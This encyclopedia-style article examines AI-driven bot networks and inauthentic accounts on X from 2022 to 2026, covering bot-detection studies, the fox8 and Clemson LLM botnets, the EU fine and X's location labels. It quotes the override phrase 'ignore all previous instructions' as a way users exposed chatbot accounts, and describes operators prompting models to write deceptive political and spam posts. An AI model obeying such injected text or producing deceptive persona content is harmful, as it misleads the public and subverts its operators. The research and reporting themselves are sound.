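# AI-driven bot networks and inauthentic accounts on X under Elon Musk

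## The dispute over bots on Twitter and what Musk promised in 2022

X, called Twitter until July 2023, is a social network where people publish short posts and reply to one another in public. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 for about $44 billion, after promising to rid it of bots. The following month OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone running fake accounts generate fluent, varied text at almost no cost. Researchers and the company still disagree about how many accounts on X are fake and whether Musk's changes made the problem better or worse.

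### Automated, AI-written, foreign-run, state-run

Part of the trouble is the word "bot", which people use for at least four different things.

An account is automated if software controls at least part of what it does. Researchers call such an account a social bot, and a group of bots with the same operator a botnet. Suppose a hobbyist in San Francisco programs an account to post every reading from a local earthquake sensor in a fixed template. That account is automated, but no AI writes its text, and its owner is neither a foreigner nor a government.

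An account is AI-written if its text comes from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and X's own chatbot, Grok. An estate agent who asks ChatGPT for a post every morning and pastes it in by hand has an AI-written account that is not a bot. If software posted the text automatically, the account would be an LLM-powered bot.

If a student in Manila types her own jokes about American politics, her account is foreign-run from her American readers' point of view. An account is state-run when a press officer uses it to type a ministry's announcements for his own country's citizens.

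Nobody in these examples is deceiving anyone. An account becomes inauthentic when it misleads others about who runs it or why, which a person typing by hand can do as well as a program. The student's account would be inauthentic if it claimed to belong to a veteran in Texas, and so would the press officer's if it claimed to belong to an ordinary citizen. Proving that an account posts from abroad therefore doesn't show that a government pays for it, and a person may have published a post even if a chatbot wrote it.

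Under its current developer rules, X allows automated accounts, such as those that post earthquake alerts, weather reports and sports scores, if their profiles carry an "Automated" label and name the operator. The company bans bots that hide what they are or impersonate people, and requires developers to get approval before launching bots that post AI-generated replies.

### Two ways of finding bots

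One way to identify bots is to score accounts one at a time. The best-known tool for this was Botometer, from Indiana University. Its makers trained a machine-learning model on accounts labelled as human or bot, and the model then rated other accounts by their resemblance to each group. It used factors such as when and how often an account tweeted to give a score from zero (human-like) to five (bot-like), according to The Independent's *Elon Musk is detecting Twitter bots with a tool*.

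Bot-detection tools like Botometer are weakest on accounts unlike those they were trained on. *Social Bots* (2023), a guide for researchers, recommends labelling a fresh batch of accounts for each new setting where feasible, and warns that some bots mix automatic and manual behaviour to avoid detection. Botometer later failed on fox8, a botnet that used ChatGPT to write its posts.

A detector also produces false positives, flagging real people as bots. Even a small error rate matters a great deal when bots are rare. If a detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of people, then in a sample of 1,000 accounts that includes 50 bots, it flags 45 bots and 95 people. A researcher who counted the flags would report that 14% of the accounts were bots, when the true share is 5%, and about two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be human.

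Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, looked for this error in published work. They inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as social bots and did not find a single one. They used the term for malicious automated accounts that try to sway public opinion, a narrower class than accounts with some automation, so their result does not mean that Twitter had no bots. But counts based on Botometer alone deserve little trust. Two of Botometer's makers, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, later partly agreed. They co-wrote *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which criticises widespread biases and hyped results in the field.

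The other way is to look for groups of accounts that behave too much alike. Researchers choose a behavior to compare, such as shared links, identical wording or the timing of posts. They measure how much each pair of accounts overlaps, then examine the clusters that overlap more than chance would explain. This can expose accounts that look normal individually. In Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022), Yang and Menczer describe accounts that act so similarly that a single entity almost certainly controls them. They compare finding these accounts to searching for needles in a haystack of hundreds of millions of daily tweets.

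Detection methods that look for coordinated groups of accounts miss fake accounts that act alone and operators who vary what each account does. LLMs make that variation easier because they can word the same message in many ways. Fans or activists who agree to post together can also look like a botnet. These methods also need posts in bulk, which became hard to get after 2023.

### Under 5% or 33%

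On April 21, 2022, while his offer for Twitter was pending, Musk tweeted that if it succeeded, "we will defeat the spam bots or die trying!" Four days later he signed the merger agreement. Twitter said he had not asked for any information on fake accounts before signing. He then began to question the company's published estimate of them, and on July 8 he announced that he was pulling out of the deal. Twitter sued to force him to complete it.

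The two sides set out their numbers in court filings made public that August, the Musk Parties in *Defendants' Verified Counterclaims, Answer, and Affirmative Defenses to Plaintiff's Verified Complaint* (2022) and Twitter in its reply (2022). The headline percentages, under 5% and 33%, measured different things.

| | Twitter | Musk Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of false or spam accounts | Under 5% | 33% |
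| Share of what | "Monetizable daily active users" (mDAU): accounts that logged in on a given day through the website, an app able to show ads, or a paid product | "Visible accounts": those that publicly tweeted, retweeted or liked |
| Period | Last quarter of 2021 | First week of July 2022 |
| Method | Human reviewers judged about 9,000 randomly chosen accounts, using public and private data | Botometer processed accounts from the Firehose, Twitter's stream of public activity |

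Musk's lawyers converted their figure to a share of mDAU, the base Twitter used. They estimated that visible accounts made up about 30% of mDAU. With a third of those fake, 10% of mDAU, or more than 20 million accounts, would be fake even if the silent 70% were all genuine.

The arithmetic works only if all the visible accounts count toward mDAU, and Twitter replied that many do not. Under Twitter's definition, an account that tweets only through outside software, and never opens a Twitter app or the website, appears in the Firehose but is not part of mDAU because Twitter cannot show it ads. Bots are likely to work this way, so a third of visible accounts could have been bots even if Twitter's figure of under 5% was correct.

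Botometer was the other weak point. Twitter pointed out that the tool had rated Musk as very likely a bot earlier that year. Yang told the BBC that the 33% figure "doesn't mean anything" because, as Newser's *Bot Researcher Doubts Elon Musk's Claims* reported, Musk's team had not specified the score at which they counted an account as a bot. The choice of cut-off could produce almost any answer. That August, Musk scored 0.9, Barack Obama 2 and Joe Biden 3, so a cut-off of 2.5 would have classified Biden as a bot. Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour* quotes an earlier interview in which Yang advised against using an arbitrary threshold to separate humans from bots.

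Musk's most popular complaint about Twitter's method, that its sample was too small, was also his weakest. In May he tweeted that Twitter's lawyers had accused him of breaking a confidentiality agreement "by revealing the bot check sample size is 100" (Fortune, 2022). But the company sampled 100 accounts a day, or about 9,000 a quarter. If the true share of bots is near 5%, a random sample of that size has a margin of error of roughly half a percentage point either way, almost regardless of whether the population is two million or two hundred million.

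Sampling theory doesn't address whether the reviewers judged each account correctly. Twitter conceded in its annual report that it had "applied significant judgment" and that the real number could be higher. Outsiders could not check, because the reviewers used private data. Musk's side had a better argument here. Twitter's own records showed that it had suspended over 14 million accounts in the first quarter of 2022 that it had also counted in that quarter's mDAU. Twitter's executives answered that they caught spam so fast that it barely affected a quarterly average. Yet 4.7 million of the accounts suspended in the last quarter of 2021 had already been counted the quarter before, so at least some had lasted for weeks. These figures don't show how many accounts were spam, since Twitter also suspended accounts for other reasons.

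No court settled the question, because Musk completed the purchase in late October 2022, before the trial. Yang and Menczer thought the percentage mattered less than both sides supposed. They wrote in Nieman Lab that automated accounts cluster around certain subjects, with far more discussing cryptocurrency than cats, so a site-wide figure of 5% or 20% is a poor guide to what any one user encounters. Yoel Roth, then a senior safety official at the company, had argued on Twitter's blog in 2021 that the existence of bots does not mean they influence anybody.

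### What Musk changed

Musk's filing also included a plan to verify all users and so limit the conversation to "actual humans". After buying Twitter, he sold blue checkmarks instead. Twitter had previously given them to accounts whose identity it had confirmed, mostly those of public figures and institutions. From November 2022, anyone could buy one for $8 a month, which Musk called "the only way to defeat the bots and trolls".

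Musk reasoned that fake accounts are profitable because each one costs almost nothing, and that charging $8 a month for a checkmark would change this. An operator with 1,000 fake accounts would owe $8,000 a month to give them all checkmarks. X also ranks subscribers' replies higher, which in principle makes bots that don't pay less visible. But paying the fee doesn't prove that an account is genuine. An operator who earns more than $8 a month from an account will treat the fee as a business expense, and gets a badge that readers had learned to trust over a decade.

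Kylie Robison, a reporter at Fortune, wrote in December 2023 that in one week she had come across a dozen or so advertisements for fake luxury goods from checkmarked accounts with few or no posts. The owner of a spam bot told her that Musk had got rid of 80% of spammers and that the checkmarked bots were hacked accounts. Her observations and the spammer's guess are not reliable measures of how common bots were, but hacking would be a weakness in Musk's scheme, since the thief gets the checkmark without paying. In *Renting credibility*, written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) consider the way X's algorithm treats the checkmark a greater danger.

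In July 2023 the company also made the fee easier to earn back by paying subscribers a share of the revenue from advertisements shown among the replies to their posts. In late 2024 it tied the payments to engagement from other subscribers. Both versions reward engagement farming, which means posting to attract replies, followers or views that can be turned into money. Someone posing as an outraged voter can now earn an income without a political sponsor, and the money buys more in Dhaka than in New York.

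The company also had fewer people to deal with fake accounts. Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that he had cut the staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. Australia's online safety regulator later reported that the number of engineers working on trust and safety had fallen by about 80%. These cuts don't prove that fake accounts increased, because software does most of the removal, but engineers have to keep that software up to date.

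The end of free data access did the most damage to outside knowledge of bots on Twitter. Researchers had relied on its application programming interface (API), the channel through which other software reads posts. The company closed free research access in 2023, and Botometer stopped scoring new accounts that year. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, reports that the commercial API then cost up to $5,000, while a free version was capped at 1,500 posts a month, which is useless for finding a botnet. Outsiders no longer had a good way to test what X reported about its own bots.

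### The European Commission's decision

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to avoid deceptive design and to open public data to researchers who study risks to society. On December 5, 2025, after a two-year investigation, the European Commission issued the first fine under the act, €120 million, against X for the deceptive design of its checkmarks, for failing to give researchers the required access to data, and for keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements.

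The Commission did not publish its reasoning, but a committee of the US House of Representatives released the 183-page decision in January 2026. Fabbri reports that the Commission objected to X keeping the look of the old identity check while giving "verified" status to anonymous subscribers. X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application. A user who wanted to know what the checkmark meant had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page. X had approved no researcher's application for data before January 26, 2024, and by May of that year it had rejected 95.8% of them. Approved researchers got a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of the monthly volume under Twitter's old academic programme.

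X appealed in February 2026 and had also paid the fine by March, according to TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026). It has since changed the checkmark's label from "verified" to "premium", according to AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). The new label addresses the complaint about wording, but buyers still get the same blue badge.

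In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for the remaining breaches. X promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data, process their applications faster and stop forbidding them to collect posts with their own software (scraping). It has until mid-January 2027 to do so and must then undergo an outside audit. The Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, had found the audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission clarified several points in response and went ahead.

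The appeal continues at the EU's General Court. On September 24, 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X there, and accused the Commission of regulatory overreach against American companies. The Commission replied the next day that it had plenty of evidence and was ready to defend the fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

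## Chatbot refusals and the fox8 botnet, 2023 to 2024

In the spring of 2023, as Twitter was ending free access to its data, anyone could search the site for "as an AI language model" and find accounts that used ChatGPT to write their posts. ChatGPT often used the phrase when it refused a request, and some operators' software posted the refusals anyway.

### How refusal text reached Twitter

An LLM-powered bot needed little code at the time. A program picked a tweet to answer and put it in a prompt with the operator's instructions, for example to write an angry reply. It sent the prompt to OpenAI's servers and posted whatever text came back. Usually this was a passable tweet, but OpenAI had trained its models to decline requests that broke its rules, such as those for harassment or disinformation. The program received a refusal the same way as any other answer, so it posted the refusal unless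 it was written to check the text. A simple keyword filter would prevent this, so refusal text mostly exposes careless operators.

In April 2023 an online researcher who goes by Conspirador Norteño noticed many accounts tweeting "I'm sorry, I cannot generate inappropriate or offensive content." He counted at least 59,645 accounts in the network, most created between 2010 and 2016, according to Vice's *AI Spam Is Already Flooding the Internet*. Some had posted a few tweets on unrelated subjects and then nothing for years, which suggested to him that the operator had bought or hijacked them.

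The $8 checkmark did not end this. In January 2024 a checkmarked account answered a tweet about Hunter Biden, the US president's son, with "I can't provide the requested response as it violates OpenAI's use case policy." *AI bots are everywhere now. These telltale words give them away* (Anchorage Daily News, 2024) cites this example and describes a video by the writer Parker Molloy of one checkmarked account after another tweeting much the same refusal.

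One of the most widely shared examples was a fake. On June 18, 2024, an account called hisvault.eth was arguing with another user when it posted what looked like a computer error message. The message listed its origin as "RU" and included a notice that the account's ChatGPT credits had expired, along with an instruction in Russian: "You will argue in support of the Trump administration on Twitter, speak English."

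The same day, a user pointed out in a note on X, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), that real errors from OpenAI's system have a different format. OpenAI investigated and agreed. According to its *Hoax* (2024), the code was invalid and got the model's name wrong, and someone had apparently written it by hand, probably in the United States. The account had previously used OpenAI's models to pick fights about fantasy gaming, motorcycles and whether the earth is flat. So some of its posts were AI-written, but the evidence that a Russian ran it was forged. The reply got five reposts and three likes, while posts about it spread at least a thousand times as far.

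Some users tried to make suspected bots reveal themselves by replying with "ignore all previous instructions" and a new task, hoping that the software would pass the reply to a language model as a prompt. DW reported that Toby Muresianu used this method to get a poem from an account posing as a disgruntled Democratic voter. Such a poem is decent evidence of a chatbot, but a person could also write one to play along, just as a person can type a refusal as a joke.

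### How Yang and Menczer found fox8

For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) systematically searched tweets from October 1, 2022 to April 23, 2023 for the phrase "as an ai language model", an idea they credit to Conspirador Norteño and another Twitter user. They found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts.

Yang and Menczer checked a sample of 100 of these accounts by hand and judged that 76% were probably people posting or retweeting something ChatGPT had written. The rest looked like LLM-powered bots, though they warned that the text was too natural for them to be certain.

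During this check, Yang and Menczer noticed that some of the bot-like accounts repeatedly linked to the same three websites: fox8.news (unrelated to the real news outlet fox8.com), cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. All three were registered on February 8 and 9, 2023. The sites shared an IP address, copied their articles from outlets such as Vox and Forbes, and showed pop-ups urging visitors to install suspicious software. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of the sites, and Yang and Menczer named this group fox8.

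If Yang and Menczer's sample of 100 was representative, roughly 2,200 of the 9,112 accounts were bots, and fox8 made up only about half of them. Because the sample is small, the number of bots outside fox8 could be anywhere from about 300 to 1,800. They did not pursue these other accounts.

A shared link doesn't prove that one operator ran the accounts, so the researchers looked at how the accounts interacted. On average, each had about 14 followers within the group and followed about 13 of its other members. These numbers varied little from account to account, whereas follower counts among real users vary enormously. The fox8 accounts were also about twelve times as likely to reply to each other as the other accounts in the search results (0.2% of pairs compared with 0.016%).

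Individually, the fox8 accounts looked ordinary. The average account had 74 followers and about 150 tweets, and most were more than seven years old. Many posted selfies, which Yang and Menczer traced to Instagram and other sites. About a quarter of the accounts' tweets were original, and the rest were replies, retweets and quotes. This mix varied much less from one account to the next than it does among people. Yang and Menczer suspect that a single program chose what each account did next, using fixed probabilities.

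The accounts' purpose seems to have been promotion. Their profiles, their most common hashtags and most of the outside accounts they amplified were about cryptocurrency and blockchains. Only about 3% of their tweets linked to the three websites.

### What the refusals show about the operator

Among the botnet's recent tweets were 1,205 self-revealing ones. Yang and Menczer sorted them by what the operator had apparently asked for.

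| Apparent request | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, hateful or negative content | 980 | 81.3% |
| Something the model could not do, such as browse Twitter | 148 | 12.3% |
| Other forbidden content, such as investment advice | 49 | 4.1% |
| Positive content | 23 | about 2% |
| Other | 5 | under 1% |

The table does not show that four-fifths of what fox8 posted was abusive. ChatGPT tended to refuse hateful requests and carry out harmless ones, and nothing in a tweet it wrote without objecting identifies the tweet as ChatGPT's. An operator who asked for abuse once in a hundred prompts could still end up with refusals that were nearly all about abuse. Yang and Menczer themselves warn of this selection bias. The accounts averaged 150 tweets each, only about one of which was self-revealing, so the table describes a small and unusual part of the botnet's output.

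Many of the 12.3% were requests for more information or replies that the model could not open a tweet. They suggest that the operator wanted the bots to talk with other users as well as spread links.

Selection bias also affects which botnets come to light. Fox8 did because its operator was careless. Menczer told Vice that such glitches probably reveal "only a very tiny tip of the iceberg." He may be right, but searching for glitches finds only careless operators, so it can't measure how many careful ones there are.

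### Why text detectors failed in 2023

Without the refusals, individual fox8 accounts were very hard to spot. Yang and Menczer first tried Botometer, a bot detector they had helped build. With a cut-off of 2.5 out of 5, it caught almost none of the bots. They had trained the current version before ChatGPT came out, and it classified fox8's profiles and behavior as human.

GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, did no better. It put the probability of AI authorship near zero even for the self-revealing tweets, which most readers would have immediately recognised as AI-written.

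OpenAI's own classifier, released in January 2023, looked more promising. OpenAI intended it for texts of at least 1,000 characters, so Yang and Menczer first joined each account's tweets into one long text. The classifier rated most of these texts as human. They then scored the tweets separately and averaged the results for each account. The fox8 accounts averaged 57.7 out of 100 and human accounts 48.6. With a cut-off of 52.7, the method reached an F1 score of 0.84 out of 1. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots.

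That figure overstates the method's performance, because Yang and Menczer chose the cut-off that worked best on the same accounts, the 1,140 bots and 1,140 people in their fox8-23 dataset. They also tried the method on Twitter at large, using a random sample of tweets from May 2023 that yielded 1,986 accounts with at least one usable tweet in English. It flagged 815 of them, or 41%.

They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious, but could not firmly attribute even those to an LLM. Many of the errors came from accounts with only one or two very short tweets, such as "thank you" and "amen", which each scored over 60.

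Suppose that 1% of the 1,986 accounts, about 20, were LLM-powered and that the method caught all of them. The other 795 flags would be wrong, so only about 2.5% of the flags would be right. If 5% of the accounts were LLM-powered, 12% of the flags would be right. For half the flags to be right when bots make up 1% of accounts, a detector can wrongly flag only about 1 in 100 people, but this one would have wrongly flagged about 40 in 100.

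OpenAI later withdrew the classifier because it could not reliably tell AI text from human text, according to *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026).

### Detectors tested in 2026

Newer detectors do far better on the fox8 accounts, mostly by using information other than their tweets. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines profile details, posting patterns and the scores of two AI-text detectors. Trained on part of the fox8-23 dataset and tested on the rest, it classified 98.46% of accounts correctly. It did equally well with profile information alone, but its accuracy fell to 82% when it used only tweets.

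The human profiles in fox8-23 come from studies done years before ChatGPT, and the bots' profiles are full of cryptocurrency terms. A detector could tell the two groups apart without learning anything about LLMs. The bots in the training and test sets also came from the same botnet, so TRACE-Bot's 98.46% score is weak evidence of how well it would do on a different one.

Even if the detector did just as well outside the test, most of its flags could be wrong. The precision and recall that Wang and colleagues report imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.75% of the people in the test. At that rate, among 10,000 accounts, 100 of them bots, it would catch about 99 bots and also flag about 173 people, so little more than a third of its flags would be correct. That is much better than 2.5%, and good enough to list accounts for someone to check, but not to suspend them automatically.

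Trokhymovych and colleagues, including Menczer, ran a harder test, in which detectors not trained on fox8 had to judge single posts. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bot post higher than a randomly chosen human post. Existing detectors had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.62, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

To imitate a bot operator, they took real discussions from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages and had two language models impersonate individual participants. The models worked from a summary of each person's views and, in half the cases, examples of their past messages. They wrote a reply at the point where the real person had replied, which produced about 264,000 pairs of human and AI-written messages for training and testing detectors. The detectors reached an AUC of up to 0.97 on new messages of the same kind, but only 0.72 on fox8. Part of the drop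 may come from the fox8 data, since Yang and Menczer could not confirm that ChatGPT had written every tweet. Still, a single short post often contains too little evidence for any detector to tell whether AI wrote it.

Chatbots have also had mixed results as bot detectors. La Gatta et al. (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, prompted open models to classify accounts in three datasets of pre-ChatGPT bots and reported accuracies of 67% to 81%. Those models were much weaker than the best of 2026, so the result isn't an upper limit on how accurately chatbots can detect bots.

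### A political network that left other traces

By 2024 some operators had moved to models that rarely refuse. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) of Clemson University described one such network on X, with at least 686 accounts that had made more than 130,000 posts since January 2024, most of them after mid-June. The accounts posed as American conservatives. They supported Donald Trump, attacked four Democratic senators and backed the losing candidates in two Republican primaries. They also posted about sport, probably as camouflage.

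The network at first used an OpenAI model. In May an account replied to Senator Sherrod Brown by introducing itself as "an AI language model trained by OpenAI." In June the operator switched to Dolphin, an open model tuned to have fewer restrictions. This avoided the refusals, but Dolphin's output sometimes included a note that it had followed its instructions, and the software posted that too. One example was a note that the tweet did not mention Israel, "as specified in the instructions."

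Other replies to strangers about American politics mentioned kittens because they included fragments of a standard set of instructions for the Dolphin model. Dolphin's creator, Eric Hartford, had published the instructions, which promised the model a $2,000 tip each time it obeyed and warned that a kitten would die each time it refused.

Linvill and Warren do not explain how they first found the network. Their main evidence that AI wrote the posts is these leaks. Kai-Cheng Yang reviewed the findings for NBC News' *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda* and supported them. The "ignore all previous instructions" trick would not have worked on these accounts because they never answered replies.

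Few people engaged with the posts. By mid-September the network had received 3,131 likes, about one for every 42 posts, and its accounts averaged 24 followers, most of them apparently fake. But the accounts posted only replies, which people can see under other users' posts without following the account. A typical reply got several dozen views. If that is near the average, the replies got several million views in total. Linvill thought AI-powered posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters in 2024, according to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024).

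Nobody has established who ran the network. Linvill and Warren thought it was too large and skilled to be the work of a lone enthusiast. They also thought a foreign government was unlikely, because the targets included a state voter ID law and a congressional primary. They leaned toward a domestic campaign, but the targets are weak evidence, since a foreign operator or a paid contractor could have picked the same ones.

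### What AI companies and investigators can see

A company that runs a chatbot can see users' prompts, which outside researchers usually can't. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes several networks that the company caught using its models to write comments for X. One, possibly a commercial operation, praised Azerbaijan in many of its comments. Another, described in OpenAI's *Corrupt Comment* (2024), attacked the anti-corruption foundation of the late Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. A third was run from Russia, and most of the X accounts that OpenAI identified in it had fewer than 100 followers.

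This works only while the operator keeps using the company's models. Anyone can run Dolphin on their own hardware, so OpenAI would have stopped seeing the Clemson network's prompts when the network switched to Dolphin in June. Some operators are less careful. Search Engine Journal reported that by July 2026 some spammers were using X's own Grok to write replies on X.

In 2024, accounts linked to VNXNet, a Vietnam-based company, advertised by showing someone going through dozens of checkmarked accounts run with generative AI and displaying what each one earned, according to Sherwood News' *Elon Musk didn't rid Twitter of bots*. X suspended the company's main account after a user drew attention to it.

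The clearest case of a state-run network came from a criminal investigation. On July 9, 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had searched 968 X accounts and seized two internet domains belonging to a Russian bot farm. According to its affidavits, a deputy editor-in-chief at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, organised the development of the bot farm's software. An FSB officer, with the Kremlin's approval and money, then set up a private organisation that used the software. X, which had already suspended many of the accounts, suspended the rest.

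It is less clear how much of these accounts' content was AI-written. According to the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), the software, Meliorator, used AI to make profile photos for invented people and could compose messages to suit each persona. As of June 2024, it worked only on X. Neither agency named a language model. The Justice Department's example posts were mostly videos of Vladimir Putin, which "Ricardo Abbott" of Minneapolis and other personas shared in late 2023. The department did not say how many people saw them.

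The operators controlled the two seized domains and had registered the accounts through email servers on them. Email addresses can link accounts regardless of what they post, but X does not make these addresses public. Investigators with a warrant could obtain such records and trace the bot farm to named institutions in Moscow. Linvill and Warren had only public posts and profiles to work from.

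## The November 2025 feature that shows where accounts are based

On November 22, 2025, X began publicly showing roughly where each account is based. Within hours, users were sharing screenshots of popular accounts that presented themselves as American patriots but that X placed in Nigeria, India and Eastern Europe.

### What "About this account" shows

The location appears in a panel called "About this account", which opens when someone taps the join date on a profile. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, had announced the feature as an experiment in October, and the company first tried it on its own employees' profiles, according to NDTV.

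X infers an account's location from "aggregated IP addresses", according to a help page quoted by Social Media Today. An IP address identifies a device's connection to the internet and usually reveals its country. Because X combines many of them, a short trip should not normally change the location shown. Users can show a broad region, such as South Asia, instead of a country, but they cannot switch the location off. Only government accounts with grey checkmarks are exempt.

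According to Indicator, a publication for digital investigators, the panel also shows how many times an account has changed its username, when X verified it, and how it connects to X, for example through the web or a particular country's app store. Some profiles also carry a warning that the location may be wrong because the account seems to use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else.

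The panel doesn't show who pays for an account, or whether it is automated or AI-written. A person typing in Lagos and a program running on a computer there get the same label, whether or not a chatbot writes the posts. At best, the panel shows that an account is foreign-run, which matters only if the account suggests otherwise. Doge Designer, which praises Musk and his companies to 1.7 million followers, turned out to be based in India, but Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025) lists it among accounts that had never claimed to be American.

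### The accounts exposed at launch

That weekend Donald Trump shared a screenshot of a post by TRUMP_ARMY_, an account whose more than half a million followers included a Republican senator. X listed the account as based in India. BBC's *How X's new location feature exposed big US politics accounts* reports that the owner then changed the profile to read "an Indian who loves America, President Trump, Musk!"

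Most of the accounts that made headlines supported Trump. *Elon Musk might have just accidentally revealed that a lot of MAGA* (Ortutay, 2025) describes several, and Gizmodo adds a self-described "Ethnically American" account in Turkey and one called "America First" in Bangladesh. There were cases on other sides too. AllSides, which compares left-wing and right-wing coverage of the same stories, collected examples from both sides of the argument over Israel and Gaza.

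| Account | How it presented itself | Followers | Location shown by X | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IvankaNews_ | Ivanka Trump fan who had posted about voting for Trump | About 1 million | Nigeria | BBC |
| BarronTNews_ | Barron Trump fan in "Mar A Lago" | Over 580,000 | Eastern Europe (Non-EU) | Ortutay |
| MAGANationX | "America First" patriot | Almost 400,000 | Eastern Europe | Gizmodo |
| Unnamed | Journalist in Gaza (he disputes the label) | 196,000 | Poland | AllSides |
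| marianatimes | Supporter of Israel | 78,000 | India | AllSides |
| Unnamed | "Proud Democrat" and "professional Maga hunter" | 52,000 | Kenya | BBC |

The owner of the Kenyan account apparently deleted it. X suspended IvankaNews_ and another account, @American, which it had listed as based in Pakistan, but did not say which rules they had broken. X bans impersonation but allows fan accounts.

In Europe, Euronews' *'Based in Russia'* (2025) reported accusations that dozens of pro-Russian and anti-EU accounts had misled people about where they were based. The BBC found several accounts that claimed to be Scottish and posted almost exclusively in favour of Scottish independence. X showed two of them, "Ewan McGregor" and "Alisa Stewart", as based in the Netherlands and connected through an Iranian Android app.

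These examples can't show what share of political accounts are foreign-run, because users went looking for embarrassing cases and shared the best ones. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who studies online manipulation, told NPR that most influencers in American politics are still real people in the United States.

### Errors, forgeries and privacy

Some labels were wrong. X placed the American author Hank Green in Japan, and three NBC journalists in countries they had recently visited. Bier blamed an older database process for estimating locations. At first the panel also showed the country where each account was created, but X removed this field soon after launch because it was unreliable for old accounts, according to Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S*. For instance, someone who had signed up through a VPN years earlier could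 appear to have joined from the wrong country.

Bier first called the information 99% accurate, then promised an upgrade that would bring it to "nearly 99.99%", Fortune (2025) reported. No outsider could check either figure. Even at 99% accuracy, many of the site's hundreds of millions of users would have the wrong label.

The label could also be used against real people. The Israeli government complained of "fake 'Gazan' accounts", and one of the accounts it meant appears to belong to the journalist whose location X had listed as Poland. He posted a video of himself in front of tents and said he had left Gaza only once, in 2012, for a master's degree in London. His stay in London might explain why X also showed his account as connected through a British app store, but not why it showed Poland.

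CBS News reported in *X's new feature reveals foreign origins of some popular U.S. political accounts* that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had found several cases of users forging screenshots to make American accounts look foreign. There was also a rumour that the Department of Homeland Security ran its account from Israel, but X had never shown a location for that account because it belongs to the government. Anyone who doubts a screenshot can check the account's profile, unless X has since suspended the account.

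An accurate label can put some users in danger. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) objected that X had published people's locations without meaningful consent, and asked it to turn the feature off or let users opt out. Its main concern was for journalists and activists who have fled governments that may pursue them abroad. Showing a region instead of a country would hide which country a dissident is in, but would help less if revealing that she had left home was itself dangerous. A VPN could hide her location, but X may then add a warning that draws attention to the VPN.

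X says it updates account locations on a delayed and randomized schedule to protect privacy, according to Android Central's *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything* (2025). This schedule makes it harder to follow someone's movements but doesn't let anyone opt out. X still showed the location labels as of October 2026, according to TechyGeeksHome's *How to Block or Hide X (Twitter) Accounts by Country* (2026).

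### Money or governments

Most of the researchers reporters asked thought money was the most likely reason someone in Lagos or Dhaka would pose as a Trump voter, at least for the large accounts. X says nearly all spam on the site is economically motivated.

The business is older than Musk's X. DiResta, in *On the Internet No One Knows You're a "MAGA patriot" in Lagos*, describes teenagers in Veles, Macedonia, who in 2016 made money from ads on websites full of sensational political stories. They tried stories about Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton, but pro-Trump stories got far more clicks, so they wrote more of those. DiResta argues that the American right has remained the most dependable market for such material, and that X now pays for it directly through its creator payments.

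An account needs a subscription, an identity check and more than five million impressions in three months to qualify for these payments. Most of the exposed accounts the BBC examined had held blue checkmarks, and the largest could plausibly have reached that many impressions. Darren Linvill, whose Clemson team exposed the pro-Trump bot network of 2024, told NPR that influencers who appear American can earn more than those who appear Indian or Russian.

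The operators had an opportunity to make money, but X has not published what it paid these accounts, so it is unclear whether they made any. There is even less evidence of state involvement in the big accounts. Three days after the launch, Fortune reported that nobody had found links between those accounts and foreign governments.

The small Scottish accounts are a better candidate. Linvill and his colleagues had long suspected that the Iranian government ran a group of supposedly British accounts that posted about Scottish independence. When he looked them up in the new panel, one was connected through an Iranian Android app. Iran has covertly promoted Scottish independence before, and accounts with so few followers are unlikely to be run for money because they would struggle to reach five million impressions. The app label doesn't prove that the government was involved, but it fits what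 the researchers already suspected for other reasons.

An account's location can also mislead people about which government is responsible. In The Cipher Brief's *X's Location Feature Exposes a Real Problem, but Does Not Fix It* (2025), Max Lesser and Leah Siskind note that Russia has previously hired people in Ghana and Nigeria to influence Americans. The person behind an account labeled "Nigeria" could therefore be working independently or for Russia. To find out which, investigators would need private records like those that exposed the Russian bot farm in 2024.

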